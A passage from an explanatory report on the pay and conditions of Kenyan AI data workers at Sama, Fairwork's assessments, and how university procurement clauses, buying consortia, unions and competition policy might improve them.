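| Standard | 2023 | 2025 | Main finding in 2025 |
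|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Yes | Yes | Pay above the legal minimum; overtime rules revised |
| Living wage | Yes | No | Sama's calculation leaves out dependants' food |
| Safe conditions | Yes | Yes | Policies now cover work-related mental illness |
| Paid leave and safety net | Yes | No | Casual workers have no paid leave or health insurance |
| Decent contracts | Yes | Yes | Contracts last as long as the client's project |
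| Secure employment | No | No | No permanent jobs, whatever the length of service |
| Fair treatment | No | No | Workers still report bullying and favouritism |
| Data and appeals | No | No | Screen monitoring has ended; other changes still under way |
| Freedom to organise | No | No | A written policy exists, but workers fear reprisals |
| Democratic governance | No | No | No recognised union or other independent body |

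In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and promises that had led to real improvements, so the lower score does not mean that conditions got worse. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier promises. Some conditions had improved, such as the match between contracts and projects.

The stricter method still relies partly on paperwork. Workers told Fairwork that they did unpaid overtime to meet targets, correct tasks and attend meetings. Sama rewrote its policy to count this time as paid, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point. Only a later assessment can show whether managers follow the new policy. Sama also refused to give Fairwork access to its sites or allow a company-wide survey, so the second assessment is based on interviews with 32 workers Fairwork found through its own contacts and a public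 call.

Even so, the audits brought changes that workers would notice, such as at least five months without night shifts for mothers returning from leave. The gains in pay were smaller. Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3 per cent, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238). A worker quoted in the report said people who had been there for more than ten years had no savings.

### When the client leaves

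Four months after the second assessment appeared, Meta ended its contract and Sama began its mass redundancies. Sama had not earned the assessment's point for secure employment, which requires a firm to offer permanent contracts after three years, consult workers about redundancies and pay severance that reflects their length of service. Sama pays no severance when a fixed-term contract runs out.

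Fairwork rewards contracts that last as long as the client's project, because they are better than a series of one-month contracts. Sama earned a point for this, but such contracts may have given its workers little protection here, because they end with the project and Meta decided when that would be.

A higher score could have secured severance pay and more consultation, but it could not have kept the work in Nairobi, because the score binds only the vendor. Fairwork has since launched a certification scheme for the companies at the top of the chain, which requires them to write its standards into their agreements with suppliers. Such an agreement could require several months' notice, or a payment to workers if the client leaves early. However, the scheme is voluntary, and a company that wants to be free to change vendors has a reason not to join.

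### Labour standards in a university's contract

Universities could give companies a reason to join. In *Reflection AI*, Graham, Alyanak and Valente propose that they set a minimum Fairwork score for AI tools and require bidders to demonstrate that they meet the principles. A labour clause in a chatbot contract might contain six duties:

1. The supplier names every company that provides people to label, rank, test or moderate material for the product.
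2. These people earn at least a living wage, as calculated by an independent body.
3. Compulsory training, tests, corrections and waiting count as paid time.
4. Anyone who reviewed violent or sexual material can get confidential health care for two years after the job ends.
5. Workers can complain to an independent body, and nobody may penalise them for it.
6. The university's auditor may inspect records and interview workers in private. If the supplier does not remedy a serious breach within 90 days, the university may leave without penalty.

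Vendor disclosure matters most, because without it the university cannot check whether suppliers meet their other duties. It may also be the hardest to obtain, since several large companies have refused to name their vendors. A supplier that fears revealing its plans to rivals could give its vendor list to the auditor in confidence.

The living wage should be calculated by someone outside the company, because companies can choose a calculation that suits them. Sama said its pay followed the Anker method, a widely used way of estimating living costs, but left out the food that workers buy for their families. Paying workers for the time they spend waiting for tasks could be expensive. A worker who earns $120 for 40 hours of tasks and waits another 8.5 hours would receive $25.50 more a week at the same hourly rate, an increase of 21 per cent. The platform would have a reason to recruit fewer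 people and keep them busier, which would help those it kept but shut out some others.

Health care is the duty a vendor is most likely to fail to meet when a contract ends, because it may have lost the income to pay for it. The money would have to be set aside in advance. If 3 per cent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama had gone into a separate fund, the fund would have received $675 a year for each worker who did 1,800 hours. Whether that is enough depends on how many workers become ill, which nobody has measured well.

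California State University already has some audit rights over the security of its data. The labour clause would extend these rights to cover how the people who worked on the model were treated.

### Scores for vendors, contracts for chatbots

Graham, Alyanak and Valente's proposal works best for services that Fairwork rates directly, such as translation and transcription platforms. A university can compare two of these and choose the one with the higher score. Chatbots have no such score. Sama's score of three points can't be used to judge ChatGPT today, since OpenAI stopped using Sama for its safety filter in 2022, and a large developer may have more than a dozen other vendors.

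With full disclosure, an auditor could work out a score for a chatbot. Suppose a developer buys 60 per cent of its data work from a vendor that scores six, 30 per cent from one that scores three, and 10 per cent from one that has never had an assessment and so counts as zero. The weighted score is

0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5.

One very bad vendor may not show up in an average, so a university might also set a minimum score for each vendor. It would have to treat a missing score as worse than a low one, or a vendor could do better by refusing assessment than by accepting it and scoring three.

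A single university has little influence over an AI developer. If a developer earned $20 billion a year, California State University's $13 million would be 0.065 per cent of that income, and the University of California's $1.2 million would be 0.006 per cent. Very low prices suggest that developers want students for reasons beyond the fee, which gives universities somewhat more bargaining power than these figures imply. But a university that pays 18 cents a month per user cannot expect the supplier to reorganise its contracting chain in return.

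### Buying together

Universities have had more success improving conditions in clothing factories when they acted as a group. In 2000, American universities and student activists set up the Worker Rights Consortium to investigate factories that make university-branded clothes. When Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras whose workers had formed a union, about a hundred universities ended or suspended their licences with the company. In November 2009 Russell agreed to open a new factory and rehire the workers.

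A later case is closer to what happened at Sama. An Indonesian clothing factory, PT Kizone, closed in 2011 without paying its workers the severance it owed them. Adidas, a former customer of the factory, had never employed the workers and at first denied any responsibility. Several universities that were Adidas customers then cut their ties with the company, which pushed it to reach a settlement with the workers in 2013.

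Since 2015, European public bodies, including universities, have shared the cost of monitoring electronics factories through an organisation called Electronics Watch. Its model contract terms require suppliers to disclose where they make their products. Its work in Thailand helped migrant workers at the manufacturer Cal-Comp recover recruitment fees they had paid.

These are gains at particular factories, and low pay is still common in both industries. Universities also have less leverage over AI developers than over clothing brands. A university owns the name on a sweatshirt and can license it to another brand, but an AI developer that loses a university still has all its other users. Electronics is the better comparison, because universities are ordinary customers there too and gain influence only by joining with others. A consortium could begin with disclosure, which costs suppliers little,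 and add the wage and health duties when several developers are competing for its contract.

### Workers' organisations

Auditors visit every year or two, while workers see every day whether managers keep to the rules. Kenya has three organisations for data workers: the African Content Moderators Union, the Data Labelers Association and Techworker Community Africa. More than 150 moderators voted to form the union in May 2023.

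So far they have gained information and access to the courts more than better pay. The union's members helped to map the industry, and the association helped with WageIndicator's pay survey and helped Fairwork find people to interview. Moderators established that Meta must answer their claims in Kenya, though the new legislation may prevent others from bringing similar claims. Neither organisation is known to have signed a collective agreement with an employer.

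Sama's management promised in a policy not to interfere with union membership or bargaining, but it had recognised no independent workers' body by October 2025. One worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech exists "on paper but not in practice", and others feared they would lose their next contract if they complained. Sama has also promised to keep complaints separate from decisions on contract renewal. Keeping this promise may help organisers more than the policy itself, because workers on six-month contracts take a risk each time they speak up.

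Platform workers face a different obstacle to organising, since they have no shared workplace and may live in different countries. Convention 193 recognises their right to organise and bargain collectively even if they are self-employed. The EU directive requires platforms to provide a private channel for workers to contact one another, which would let organisers reach people they have never met.

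### Whether more competition would help

Breaking up the largest AI companies, or helping new ones enter the market, would address the complaint about market concentration. It could either help or harm data workers. More developers might compete for workers and raise their pay, but they would also compete for customers, and lower chatbot prices would leave less money for labour.

The monopsony formula can show both effects. The wage is v × e / (1 + e), where v is the value of an hour's work to the buyer and e measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. These figures are invented:

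| | Value of an hour (v) | Workers' response (e) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before competition increases | $4 | 1 | $2.00 |
| Cheaper chatbots, same choice of employers | $3 | 1 | $1.50 |
| Cheaper chatbots, more choice | $3 | 2 | $2.00 |
| Cheaper chatbots, much more choice | $3 | 3 | $2.25 |

Workers gain only if their choice of employers grows enough to make up for the fall in chatbot prices. That seems likely for lawyers and programmers, whose pay has already risen as developers compete for them. It is doubtful for workers who do routine labelling, because a new developer can buy labelling from the same vendors and platforms as its rivals, leaving them with no more employers than before. New developers may also treat workers worse, as the reports on Chinese companies' hiring in Kenya suggest.

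Competition policy could help more if it dealt with the labour market directly. A right to take ratings and work history from one platform to another would make it easier for workers to leave a bad one. Regulators could also investigate agreements not to hire particular workers, such as the one the Nairobi moderators allege. The American merger guidelines already tell officials to consider whether a deal would reduce competition for workers as well as for customers.

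Competition law can also hinder collective bargaining. In many countries, self-employed people who agree on a minimum price break the rules against cartels, so labellers who jointly demanded seven cents a task instead of five could face the same charge as companies that fix prices. In 2022, the European Commission issued guidelines exempting many self-employed people who work alone, including those on platforms, from these rules when they bargain collectively.
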